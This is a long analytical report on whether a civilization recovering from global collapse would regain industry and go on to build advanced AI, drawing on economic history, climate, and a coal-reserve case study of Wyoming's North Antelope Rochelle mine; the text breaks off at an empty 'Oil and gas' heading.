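# Whether a Civilization Recovering from Collapse Would Rebuild to Advanced AI

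## What collapse, recovery and "never" mean

People who study nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other global catastrophes ask how many people would die and whether the survivors could rebuild. The second question matters for forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human intellectual work, because these forecasts usually assume that power grids, universities and chip factories will keep running until then. If civilization collapsed first, that kind of AI might arrive centuries or millennia late, or never. Which is more likely depends on factors such as how much coal people could reach with simple tools, whether they could smelt iron without it, how well small populations retain skills, and how hard it would be to build a modern chip industry a second time.

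In this report, a *collapse* is a large, lasting, worldwide loss of industry, institutions and technical capacity that leaves some people alive. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Civilizational collapse* defines it more loosely, as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across nearly the whole world and for an extended period. A fall in population alone can meet the Forum's definition, so a pandemic that killed half of humanity but left the factories standing and enough people to run them would be a collapse by that definition but not by this report's.

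*Recovery* means regaining roughly the technology people had before the collapse, and *recovery time* is the number of years this takes, if it happens. *Advanced AI* means AI that can do most human intellectual work, including research, well enough to transform the economy. *Permanent non-recovery*, the "never" outcome, means that humanity ends without regaining its pre-collapse technology.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that a civilization can recover without reproducing today's institutions or technologies, as long as people keep, or can restore, the capacity for a viable future. That seems a fair test of whether a catastrophe was existential. It is less useful for a question about AI, since a well-governed world of farmers might pass it and still have no computers. This report does agree that a civilization need not rebuild the same technologies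 to recover. One that ran on water power and charcoal would count as recovered if its machines could do about what ours do.

### From Parfit's comparison to "crunches"

Philosophers came to this subject through their work on extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. His comparison assumes, without argument, that the remaining 1% (about 80 million people today) would eventually rebuild civilization. If they never did, the 99% war would destroy much of the same future as the total one. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the assumption explicit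 when he retells the example in *High risk, low reward*, saying that recovery would take centuries.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called sudden extinction a "bang", and a future in which human life continues but its further development is permanently blocked a "crunch". One of his examples of a crunch is a primitive society that never regains current technology. Recovery could be harder because the easiest coal, oil and minerals may be gone, he argued, but surviving records could make it easier. He judged crunches much less likely than bangs. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, still counts irrecoverable collapse among the existential risks.

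*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) examines the years after a catastrophe in more detail than Parfit or Bostrom did. It sorts possible futures into four kinds: the status quo continues, a catastrophe strikes, some technology transforms civilization, or people spread into space. A civilization can pass from one to another, so survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild and go on to the technological transformation that an unbroken civilization would have reached earlier. The paper tentatively concludes that extinction may not deserve categorically more attention than very large disasters with survivors, partly because Baum and colleagues doubted that industry would return.

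### How far society falls

The mildest setback that would affect AI is the loss of the factories that make advanced chips, the processors companies use to train today's AI. If a war destroyed these factories but spared farms, power stations, steelworks and universities, it would fall short of a collapse. Engineers would still have most of their tools and colleagues and could start rebuilding at once, though AI development would slow as the existing chips wore out.

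Baum and colleagues consider more severe collapses. In one, people lose industry, including the power grid and steelworks, but can still feed themselves by farming. In a worse one, they lose farming too, and live by hunting and gathering or on whatever supplies they can find. Industry needs the food surplus that farming provides, so a catastrophe that ended farming would probably end industry as well, but one that ended industry could leave farming intact. Survivors who had lost both would have to regain farming first.

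Baum and colleagues sketched how the probability might divide between three outcomes for farming and for industry: people never lose it, lose it and regain it, or lose it for good. They gave farming a substantial chance of surviving and only a small chance of being lost permanently. They gave industry a fairly small chance of surviving the catastrophe, even where people still farm, and comparable chances of being regained and of never being regained. They were more pessimistic about industry mainly because it arose independently only once, in Britain, and perhaps through a run of luck. The sketches have no numbers, so they support only rough comparisons.

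The depth of the fall also affects the length of a delay, which could reach hundreds of thousands of years. Farming began in the present warm period between ice ages, which has lasted about 10,000 years. Such periods come roughly every 100,000 years, and Baum and colleagues offer a rough starting estimate that one in three has a climate suited to the invention of farming. Survivors who lost farming and missed the present warm period would then wait something like 300,000 years on average, about as long as people with minds like ours have existed. This number is very shaky, and they warn that three warm periods are too few to generalize from. Greenhouse gases may also extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, which would give survivors far longer to reinvent farming.

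Extinction is more severe than any of these outcomes, but the line between it and permanent non-recovery isn't sharp. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asked only whether a collapse would lead to extinction fairly directly, within decades, and treated indefinite technological stagnation as a separate problem. But a small group might survive for many generations, as people on remote islands have done, and then die out through disease, a natural disaster or fighting among themselves. Estimates of the smallest population that could last run from 150 people to 40,000, according to Baum and colleagues, and some researchers reject the idea of a fixed minimum. A group like that would never recover and would later go extinct, but the order doesn't affect whether anyone ever builds advanced AI.

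### The arithmetic of "never"

For a collapse to rule out advanced AI forever, the collapse has to come before the AI does, and then the survivors have to fail to recover:

P(collapse prevents advanced AI forever) = P(collapse comes first) × P(no recovery after it)

If each factor is 5%, as an illustration, the product is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one chance in 400. That leaves a 4.75% probability that a collapse comes first, people recover, and advanced AI arrives much later than it otherwise would have.

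Published guesses about the chance of collapse vary widely and mostly cover a whole century. *High risk, low reward* reports that in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year. At that pessimistic rate, the 5% chance of collapse used for the first factor corresponds to a wait of about seven years for advanced AI. A lower yearly risk would reduce the 5%, and a longer wait would raise it.

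The second factor is the one that the evidence about coal, iron and lost skills can shift. With the chance of collapse held at 5%, the results are:

| Chance of no recovery after a collapse | Advanced AI never | Advanced AI delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.05% | 4.95% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 4.75% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Someone who took the industry sketch from Baum and colleagues literally, as a 50% chance of recovery, would use the bottom row, where "never" is ten times as likely as in the illustration.

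That second factor is also an average over collapses of very different depth, which can hide which of them contribute most of the risk. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance of a milder collapse, after which recovery fails 1% of the time, and a 1% chance of a much worse one, after which it fails 21% of the time. The total is still 0.25% (0.04% plus 0.21%), but more than four fifths of it now comes from the rarer event. So even strong evidence that people would recover from a milder collapse might barely lower the chance of "never".

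Forecasting questions with a closing date blur these distinctions. Suppose a question asks whether anyone will have built advanced AI by the end of 2200, and a collapse in 2035 has a recovery time of 1,000 years. People would regain today's technology around 3035, more than eight centuries after the question resolved "no". If every recovery were that slow, a forecaster should put the whole 5% on "no", and a reader who took this for the chance of "never" would overstate that chance twentyfold. If recovery took 100 years, people would regain today's technology by 2135 and have 65 years left to build advanced AI, so the forecaster should move some of the 5% to "yes".

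A thousand-year delay is only a millionth of Parfit's billion years, but Baum and colleagues show that it can still matter, depending on whether and how growth stops. They compare a civilization that grows as 2^t, doubling in every unit of time, with one that starts *n* units later and grows as 2^(t−n). While both keep growing, the later one is smaller by a factor of 2^n. If growth stops at a fixed size, the later one catches up and has lost only the time. If growth never stops, or stops on a fixed date (for instance, because the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies out of reach), the later one stays smaller for good. They expect the settled core of a spacefaring civilization to broadly resemble the case with a size limit.

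### Recovery to what, and from when

The two-factor calculation treats recovery as one event, but a civilization can recover to different levels of technology. Survivors who regained steam power could pump out mines and run railways. With the industry of the 1950s, they would have electric grids, antibiotics and a few room-sized computers. The computing of 2026 needs chips with billions of transistors, made by a supply chain that crosses several continents. For this kind of reason, *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, another piece from the Effective Altruism Forum, replaces the single "recovery" with a series of states, including a short-term struggle for survival, a preindustrial state and an industrial one, and gives each transition between them its own probability.

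Most published estimates of recovery stop short of AI, so a reader has to estimate the remaining steps. Suppose survivors have a 90% chance of regaining basic industry, a 90% chance of getting from there to 2026 computing, and a 90% chance of going on to advanced AI. The chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so a 10% risk of failure at each step becomes a 27% risk overall. Equal odds probably understate the chance of completing the later steps. The first time, it took more than two centuries to get from the earliest working steam engines to the 1950s, and only about 75 years to get from there to today's AI. A society that already has engineers, laboratories and growing wealth may be more likely to complete the last step than the earlier ones, even if it is the most intricate.

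What counts as full recovery also depends on when the collapse happens. After a collapse in 1990, it would have meant regaining desktop computers and an internet that few people used, and capable AI would still have required decades of work on chips and machine learning. A collapse now would leave behind capable AI models as files, and chips that could run them for as long as somebody kept them powered and in repair. Survivors would also know that such machines are possible, which nobody knew in 1990. But they would have more technology to regain, and people have burned another 36 years' worth of the easiest coal since then. Older statements about recovery refer to the technology of their own time. When Bostrom wrote of a society that never gets back to current technology, he meant the technology of 2002. Survivors who regained only that much would have escaped his crunch, but they would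 still have to redo more than two decades of computing to reach the models of 2026.

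## Rome, Song China and Britain: would farming and industry arise again?

Many societies invented farming, but arguably only one invented industry, which is the main reason Baum and colleagues were less hopeful that industry would return. The case for expecting farming to return is fairly solid. Whether to doubt the return of industry depends on why Britain industrialized when it did, which economic historians still dispute.

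### Farming began many times

The economist Andrea Matranga writes in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) that hunter-gatherers took up farming independently in at least seven parts of the world between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago: the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated species independently, but even seven is too many to put down to luck.

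Yet for most of our species' existence, nobody farmed. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, attribute this to the climate. Greenland ice shows that temperatures during the last ice age often jumped within a decade or two. Off California, the sea warmed and cooled by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since the ice age ended. People who had spent generations learning to live on one kind of grass seed could lose it within a lifetime. Many regions were also dry, and plants were short of carbon dioxide. *Uncooling the planet* (2025) puts the level at 180 to 200 parts per million in the coldest periods, when growing wild cereals offered little advantage over gathering food.

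About 11,600 years ago the climate became warmer, wetter and far steadier. Richerson and colleagues argue that from then on farming was compulsory in the long run, because farmers could feed more people from the same land and put growing pressure on their neighbours. Yet in Australia and much of western North America, people still lived by hunting and gathering when Europeans arrived thousands of years later, some of them on land well suited to crops.

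Matranga thinks stronger seasons led people to farm. He thinks a mild climate can't be the whole explanation, since people near the Equator had one for tens of thousands of years without farming. By 12,000 years ago, changes in the Earth's orbit had made the difference between summer and winter sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. People who faced a hungry season every year began to store wild food and settled beside their stores, which made it easier to start planting. In his data, people took up farming at least 1,000 years earlier in places where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C larger.

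On either account, all seven inventions of farming followed the same change in the planet's climate, so they weren't independent trials. They are good evidence that people who have such a climate will invent farming somewhere, but we can learn little from them about how often such a climate occurs.

Survivors of a collapse, though, wouldn't have to domesticate wheat again from wild grasses. Rodriguez, in an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, notes that even people who had stopped farming could look for older crop varieties in the world's seed vaults. She thinks that survivors who rotated their crops, fertilized them with manure, wood ash and crushed bone, and made ploughs and simple machines could approach the productivity of British farming just before industrialization. At that level, one farm worker can feed five other people.

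The researcher Florian Jehn is more doubtful in Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024). He thinks the step from hunting and gathering to farming is unlikely to happen again because it took so long the first time, though he would raise the odds if climate explains the delay. His argument applies better to people who start with wild plants than to people who already have a domesticated crop such as maize. He is more confident about the next step, from villages to states and cities, which societies in China, Europe and the Americas took independently.

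### Farming in a much hotter world

When Rodriguez published the draft, more than two years after she had stopped working on it, she wrote that technological stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors who had lost farming could then go without it for millennia.

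The philosopher William MacAskill largely accepts that the warming would last. In the *End Notes* to his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*, he cites models in which about 80% of the warming remains after 10,000 years, and he expects the loss of ice sheets to offset most of the decline.

MacAskill is less worried about how severe the warming would be. In his notes, he uses an estimate from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, of 1.65°C of warming for each trillion tonnes of carbon, and adds a quarter for other greenhouse gases. Burning three trillion tonnes of carbon, roughly all the fossil fuel on Earth, would then warm the planet by 3 × 1.65 × 1.25, or about 6°C. With the IPCC's likely range, the result is between 4 and 9°C. According to a study MacAskill cites, the major food crops die at between 40 and 50°C. If the world warmed by 15°C, parts of the tropics would pass those limits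 for some of the year, but North America, Europe and China would not. The IPCC also found that 5°C of local warming has almost no effect on yields in temperate regions.

A crop can fail to set grain at temperatures well below the one that kills it, so staying under the lethal limit doesn't guarantee a harvest. Yields on modern farms may also be a poor guide to what people could grow without irrigation pumps, pesticides or plant breeders. The ice-age obstacle that Richerson and colleagues stress most was an unstable climate, so it matters whether a hot climate would be stable, which average temperatures don't show.

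Still, a collapse in the near future would stop most fossil-fuel burning long before people had used three trillion tonnes. Crops would have plenty of carbon dioxide and, on MacAskill's figures, could grow on whole continents. Heat might force people to abandon tropical farmland and slow the return of farming elsewhere, but it's hard to see how it would prevent farming everywhere for good.

### Rome and Song China

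Some historians think that two preindustrial economies came close to industrializing. The Roman Empire covered more land than the European Union does now, and perhaps a tenth of its people had incomes well above subsistence, according to scholars cited in *What We Owe The Future*. Rodriguez writes that between the 1st century BCE and the 1st century CE, the empire's population, trade and coal production grew, people bought more consumer goods and ate more meat, and property rights gave them a reason to invest. The growth didn't last, and over the following centuries the western empire weakened and broke up. Europeans even forgot how to build with concrete.

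Song China had more of the machines. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), the Chinese had movable-type printing, blast furnaces, the magnetic compass, water-powered textile machinery, and ships that carried 200 to 600 tons of freight and crews of about a thousand. Rodriguez, drawing on Eric Jones's book *Growth Recurring*, reports that cast iron output soared. Harvests grew faster than the population, which may have more than doubled in some regions during the 11th century. This growth stalled in the 13th century, as the Mongols conquered the Song.

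If conquest stopped Song China's growth, the case is an encouraging precedent, because a farming society would have come most of the way to industry some 700 years before Britain and then lost a war. Caprettini (2025) writes in *Nobel Prize in Economics* that no burst of growth before 1800 lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics or natural disasters undid it.

But printing, the compass and ironworking all survived the Mongols, and China later had long periods of peace and prosperity in which it didn't industrialize. The Yangzi Delta was among the richest and most commercial parts of 18th-century China, yet it remained a region of farms and handicrafts. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz asked, "Why wasn't England the Yangzi Delta?" O'Brien pays tribute to this question in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* Pomeranz treated England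 as the exception that needs explaining. If he was right, a rebuilt civilization could become prosperous, literate and commercial, and then go many centuries without industrializing.

### Why Britain went further

Historians disagree about how many conditions had to coincide for Britain to industrialize. The more that were needed, the less likely a rebuilt civilization is to repeat them by chance.

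Some think a growing population with money to spend was enough to start an industrial revolution. If so, Rome and Song China were ready for industry and had bad luck, and survivors who rebuilt large markets would probably industrialize sooner or later. This is the most hopeful explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the number of times such markets didn't lead to industry. The Dutch, for instance, had rich consumers and busy ports in their Golden Age but didn't start an industrial revolution.

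Others stress natural resources, above all coal and the produce of colonies. If Britain needed easily mined coal to industrialize, a second attempt would depend on how much is left. But coal may have mattered less at the start than it did later. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (1975) works with the common view that cotton led the way and that the decisive inventions were two spinning machines, James Hargreaves's jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. Workers turned the jenny by hand, and the water frame ran on water power. Crafts (2014) stresses in *Industrialization* that steam took a long time to have much effect on productivity. So survivors could perhaps start an industrial revolution with water power, although they would need more energy to keep it going.

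Colonies explain less about why Britain industrialized. Several European countries grew rich on Atlantic trade in sugar and enslaved people, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr finds it hard to see why that trade would have set off an industrial revolution only in Britain. A rebuilt civilization may therefore not need overseas empires to industrialize.

High wages could also have pushed British employers towards machines. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans in the 14th century, and European wages more than doubled over the next century, perhaps because each survivor had more land. Where labour was expensive and coal was cheap, a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself. If high wages were what mattered, a collapse that killed most people but spared land and tools might even help industry return, provided enough people remained to buy what the machines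 made. But the Black Death struck nearly all of Europe, and industry first appeared some four centuries later, in Britain. Arthur Young in 1790 and Thomas Malthus in 1824 also thought that French workers earned less because they got less done, which would mean that French labour was not really cheaper for the same work.

Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his own explanation, which starts with what people knew. Before the Industrial Revolution, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), craftsmen knew that their methods worked but not why, and the natural philosophers who studied why had little contact with workshops. Important inventions such as the printing press therefore didn't lead to the stream of improvements that would follow today, and incomes in Britain and Sweden barely grew between the early 14th and early 18th centuries.

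The Scientific Revolution brought together knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things. Engineers improved the steam engine once they understood atmospheric pressure and vacuums, and steelmakers made better steel once they understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. Britain also had many artisans who could turn a drawing into a working machine.

Of these explanations, Mokyr's implies the biggest head start for survivors over Rome and Song China. If enough books last, survivors won't have to rediscover atmospheric pressure or electromagnetism. They would still have to train artisans, and it is hard to learn a trade from a book.

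Mokyr also thinks that growth can't last unless a society lets new methods ruin old businesses. He argues that Britain's Parliament gave rival interests a place to bargain and fewer chances to block change outright. It's much harder to say what this implies after a collapse, which could destroy guilds and monopolies or leave local rulers with more power to protect their friends.

### What one industrial revolution can show

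Crafts explained in 1975 why this debate is so hard to settle. Suppose the date at which a country makes the decisive inventions, Y, depends on its features, X₁ to Xₙ, such as its coal, its wages and its laws:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Each *b* measures how much a feature moves the date earlier or later, and *e* stands for chance and anything the list leaves out. With only one industrial revolution to study, nobody can estimate any of the *b*s. Some features that historians credit because Britain had them may have held it back. Chance may also have been strong enough to put Britain first even if France had the better prospects. Crafts compares this to Walsall's 2–0 win over Arsenal, a much stronger team, in the 1932–33 FA Cup. Few people would have bet on Walsall to win most of a long series of matches against Arsenal.

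In *Why England?*, the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth tried to measure the role chance played. They modelled the English economy from 1700 to 1850, then reran the model with figures for other countries. They estimated a probability below 25% that France would have moved into manufacturing faster than Britain. Britain was therefore more likely to lead, but a French lead would not have been astonishing.

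Crafts separates the question of why England industrialized first from the question of why any country industrialized in the 18th century. Which country came first hardly matters for a rebuilt civilization. He suggests that an observer in 1700 might have put the chance that someone in Europe would make the decisive inventions by 1800 at close to 100%, without being able to name the country. If he is right, industry was a likely result of conditions in 18th-century Europe, and survivors would need to recreate something like those conditions.

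Rodriguez adds that only one industrial revolution would appear in the record even if others were on the way. By the 18th century, goods and ideas travelled around the world, so other countries could copy Britain before industrializing on their own. In an invented example, two countries each have a 0.5% chance of industrializing in any year, an average wait of 200 years, and once one succeeds, the other copies it 50 years later. The chance that the second country industrializes independently during those 50 years is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. In the other 78% of histories, there is only one independent industrial revolution, even though the second country would eventually have industrialized without copying.

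If industry were a hundred times rarer, with an average wait of 20,000 years, 99.75% of histories with any industrial revolution would have exactly one. Seeing only one is therefore about 1.3 times as likely if industry is very rare as if it is common (99.75 ÷ 78), which is barely evidence that it is rare.

The long wait before industrialization matters more. People had farmed for around 10,000 years by then, so the yearly chance of industrializing must have been far below 0.5% for most of that time. Rodriguez's best guess is that the right conditions come together about once in 10,000 years.

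The Americas provide similar evidence, and copying can't explain why they had no industrial revolution of their own. Almost nothing from Europe or Asia reached the farming societies there until 1492, so nobody from outside could have prevented one before then. By 1500 people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years and, as MacAskill acknowledges in his notes, were not close to industrial technology. He leaves open whether they would have industrialized later, whether their societies had settled into a stable state without industry, or whether industry is very hard to reach. European conquest made it impossible to observe which was true.

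That is a reason to expect a long delay if survivors lose nearly everything, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent barrier, since no society in the Americas, Rome or Song China had seen an engine or owned a textbook on how to build one. MacAskill thinks knowledge of industrial processes would very probably survive a collapse, and that people who wanted to industrialize again would, on balance, face fewer barriers than the first time.

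### Hiroshima and the city of Rome

People who expect a quick recovery sometimes point to Hiroshima. In August 1945 a bomb with the force of 15,000 tonnes of TNT destroyed most of the city. Hiroshima had an estimated 255,000 to 343,000 people before the bombing and 357,000 by 1955. According to *What We Owe The Future*, some services resumed within days, though they were limited and some operated from outside the blast area. The Bank of Japan's branch let customers make withdrawals on trust because most of its account records had burned. Photographs taken years later show large parts of the city in ruins, so the population figures make the recovery look more complete than it was.

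The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries CE and didn't pass that number again until the 1930s. Other cities took over some of its role, but London became the first in western Europe to reach a million in modern times only in the early 19th century, some 1,600 years after Rome's peak.

Rome stayed small because the empire whose grain and taxes had supported it broke up, and nothing remained that could support a million people, not because Romans had forgotten how to build houses. Hiroshima lost most of its buildings and a large share of its people, but Japan still had a government, farms, railways and factories elsewhere in the country could supply the city, and American aid brought in food.

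A worldwide collapse would resemble the fall of Rome more than the bombing of Hiroshima, because nobody outside it could send steel, seed or engineers. If one region came through much better off than the rest, it might help its neighbours as the rest of Japan helped Hiroshima, and they could copy its industry as other countries once copied Britain's. Without such a region, survivors would have to learn from books, ruins and one another, and could find recovery harder than western Europeans did after Rome fell. Constantinople, the Islamic world and China kept schools and workshops going while western Europe's cities shrank, and Europeans later learned from all three.

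## The North Antelope Rochelle mine: is there enough coal left?

Survivors who learned from old books how to build a steam engine would still need fuel for it. Britain had plenty of coal near the surface when its engines were crude, and people have been mining the coal that is easiest to reach ever since. If too little of it remains, a collapse could be permanent however much the survivors knew.

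### The "one-shot affair"

In 1953 the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued that humanity was using up its stored energy and would eventually have to live on what it could collect each year. Coal and oil had built up over 500 million years, and he expected the oil to last about a century and the coal well under 500 years. He thought his conclusion would hold even if the true figures were two or three times higher.

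The astronomer Fred Hoyle went further in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*. He wrote that with coal, oil and rich ores gone, no species "however competent can make the long climb" to high technology. He called this "a one-shot affair" and thought it was true of every planet. Hoyle was answering people who expected another intelligent species to take over if humans failed. Unlike that species, survivors of a collapse would start out knowing a good deal about engines, but they would face the same shortage of coal, oil and rich ores.

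The argument rests on three premises:

1. An industrial revolution needs cheap fuel that packs a lot of energy into each ton.
2. People have already used up the fuel that is easy to reach.
3. Reaching the rest takes machines that only an industrial society can build.

If all three are true, survivors need industry to get the fuel they need to rebuild industry. This could happen even with vast reserves left, because miners generally take the cheapest coal first and the rest could be too deep for survivors to reach. Whether industry could start on charcoal or water power instead is a separate question. The claims about which coal is left and what it takes to dig it can be tested on a real mine.

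### How much coal one mine holds

North Antelope Rochelle, an open-pit mine in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, is the world's largest coal mine. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill estimates that its coal holds about 24 exajoules of energy. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, slightly less than the energy in the coal the mine now produces in a year. By his figures, the mine holds more than half as much energy as the 44 exajoules the whole world used between 1800 and 1850.

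The 44 exajoules figure makes sense only as energy from coal, not as all the energy people used. About a billion people were alive then, and if each burned a tonne of firewood a year, the wood alone would have supplied 44 exajoules in about three years. Coal is also the more useful comparison, because the worry is that survivors won't have any.

The mine's own figures allow a check on the 24 exajoules. Lohkamp and Kyle (2022), in *Technical Report Summary North Antelope Rochelle Mine*, a geologist and an engineer at the mine's owner, Peabody, reported reserves of 1,484 million tons at the end of 2021. These are American short tons of 2,000 pounds. The coal averages 8,895 British thermal units (Btu) per pound, and one Btu is about 1,055 joules, so each ton contains

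8,895 × 2,000 × 1,055 ≈ 18.8 billion joules.

That makes 28 exajoules in all, so MacAskill's number was somewhat low when his book came out in 2022. It is about right now because mining has continued. Peabody's *North Antelope Rochelle Mine* lists an output of 65 million tons in 2025 and remaining reserves of 1.23 billion tons, or 23 exajoules. Peabody's 2020 fact sheet, also titled *North Antelope Rochelle Mine*, listed reserves of 1.7 billion tons.

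MacAskill's notes put the world's surface coal reserves in 2010 at 7,800 exajoules and fossil fuel use from 1800 to 1980 at about 7,400 exajoules. On these figures, survivors could repeat the first 180 years of industrialization on surface coal alone.

The comparison slightly overstates how far the coal would go. Companies have dug up perhaps 1,000 exajoules of surface coal since 2010, and the world has burned more than twice as much fossil fuel since 1980 as in the 180 years before. Surface coal alone would not have replaced all the fossil fuel burned up to 2026. But by 1980 people had nuclear reactors, large dams, solar cells and microprocessors, and survivors who reached that level of technology would have other ways to keep developing.

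### Digging without draglines

"Surface coal" in a table of reserves means coal that a company can profitably dig from an open pit with modern machines. At North Antelope Rochelle, these machines include trucks that carry 400 tons and draglines, which are giant excavators with buckets of up to 135 cubic yards. Using these machines, roughly 1,125 employees each produce about 58,000 tons a year.

Most of the mine's easily reached coal is gone. According to Lohkamp and Kyle, holes drilled across the whole lease over the decades reached the seam at an average depth of 167 feet and a minimum depth of 10 feet. The remaining coal is about 325 feet down on average. The seam is very good, about 70 feet thick, but it is too deep to reach quickly with hand tools.

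To uncover one acre of the coal by hand, workers would have to remove about 520,000 cubic yards of rock, or nearly four million if they sloped the sides at 45 degrees to keep them from falling in. If each worker moved five cubic yards a day, which is optimistic when most of the rock has to come up a long ramp, a thousand workers would dig the sloped pit for more than two years before they reached any coal. The acre would hold about 120,000 tons, so each ton would take a little over six days of one worker's labour, plus the labour of cutting and lifting the coal.

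Early steam engines turned only about 1% of the heat in coal into useful work. Even at that efficiency, one ton of this coal would yield about 190 million joules of work, roughly what a labourer does in 75 days. The coal would therefore provide more work than digging it required, even if the digging took several times as long as I've assumed here.

 

The rock is also fairly soft. Its sandstones are roughly half as strong as ordinary concrete, and its clays are weaker still by a wide margin. Feeding a thousand diggers for two years before the pit produced any coal would be harder. That would take a farm surplus and a government or rich landowner able to plan that far ahead.

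Survivors would probably mine underground anyway, rather than dig an open pit. British miners were working several hundred feet down in the 18th century with picks, horses and the first steam engines, which craftsmen built to pump water out of mines. This is the best evidence against the third premise, since those craftsmen had no industrial society to supply them. Mining coal at 325 feet doesn't require modern equipment, though mining it a mile down or under the sea might well.

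If the collapse came while the mine was still working, survivors would find coal already uncovered in the pits and up to 170,000 tons, about a day's output, stored in silos and sheds. Miners could cut into the exposed seam from the side, but they would have to find the working end of the pit, because Peabody fills in the old workings as it goes. An exposed seam can also catch fire. Along the eastern edge of the mine, where the coal once came to the surface, it burned long ago and baked the rock above it.

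### Water, quality and distance

Peabody pumps groundwater and floodwater out of the pits and uses wells to drain some of the rock ahead of them. Without pumps, the pit walls would weaken and parts of the mine would flood, mainly in the west, where the coal is cracked and full of water. Lohkamp and Kyle put a wall's safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, at more than 1.6 when the wall is dry but about 1.2 when water stands 160 feet above the seam. But the region gets only about 17 inches of rain a year, and much of the coal in the centre and east is fairly dry, so flooding would make only some of the pits inaccessible.

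The coal is mediocre. It is 27% water, so a ton gives perhaps 70% of the heat of good British steam coal. It has little ash or sulphur and would burn well enough under a boiler. Survivors couldn't turn it into coke, the baked coal used in blast furnaces, so they would need another fuel to make iron.

Distance looks like the worst problem for this mine. The nearest sizeable towns, Gillette and Douglas, are 64 and 69 miles away across dry grassland, and the coal leaves by rail for more than 70 power plants. A horse and cart would need several days to haul a ton to either town. British coal was often close to a river or the sea, and ships carried it cheaply from Newcastle to London. Survivors in Wyoming could use horses to pull wagons along the old railway, as British collieries did before locomotives, if the track was still sound and nobody had taken the rails for scrap.

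After a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, industry would be much more likely to restart in Australia than on the plains of Wyoming, because Australia has surface coal, harbours and spare food. Halstead writes in *Should we buy coal mines?*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that about three quarters of Australia's coal is exported, so railways already connect the mines to the ports. Australian farms also produce about six times as many calories as Australians eat, according to MacAskill's notes.

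If depth, water and distance put 99% of the world's surface coal out of reach, survivors could still use 68 of the roughly 6,800 exajoules left since 2010, which is more than the world burned between 1800 and 1850. If that coal lay near where they lived, they could start with it and then build better pumps and railways to reach more. Rodriguez expected scarcer resources to slow recovery, and the evidence from this mine fits that better than it fits Hoyle's claim that recovery is impossible.

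### Will the coal still be there?

At the 2025 rate of mining, North Antelope Rochelle has about 19 years of coal left. In the plan that Lohkamp and Kyle describe, output tapers off and the last coal comes out in 2047. If a collapse came at the end of 2035, survivors would find about 580 million tons there, or 11 exajoules. By 2060, the mine's reserves would be gone and its pits refilled and covered with grass. There would still be coal nearby, partly because the reserves end at the edge of Peabody's leases in places where the coal itself continues. The Powder River Basin as a whole has more than 40% of all American coal reserves, but the seam gets deeper to the west.

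The world's surface coal will last longer. People now burn about 165 exajoules of coal a year, and perhaps 40% of that, or 66 exajoules, comes from open pits. If companies add nothing to the 6,800 exajoules of reserves, it lasts as follows:

| Surface coal dug each year | Years until it runs out |
| --- | --- |
| 33 exajoules (half today's rate) | about 205 |
| 66 exajoules (today's rate) | about 105 |
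| 165 exajoules (open pits supply all coal) | about 40 |

These figures are rough. Reserves grow when prices rise or geologists find more coal, and the shallowest coal will run out well before the rest. Still, the figures suggest that the depletion argument is weak for a collapse in the next few decades and could become strong for one in the 22nd century.

Much depends on demand, which is hard to predict. American coal power capacity has fallen by about 46% since 2010, according to Peabody's annual report, *2025 Form 10-K* (2026). But Peabody expects American coal use to rise in 2026, partly because data centres need more electricity, and says that power companies have put off closing some coal plants. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects Peabody's mines in the basin to produce 76 million tons in 2026, down from 84.5 million in 2025 and below Peabody's own forecast of 82 million. Cheap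 gas from fracking caused part of coal's decline, but gas may not keep displacing coal, according to MacAskill's notes.

### Oil and gas

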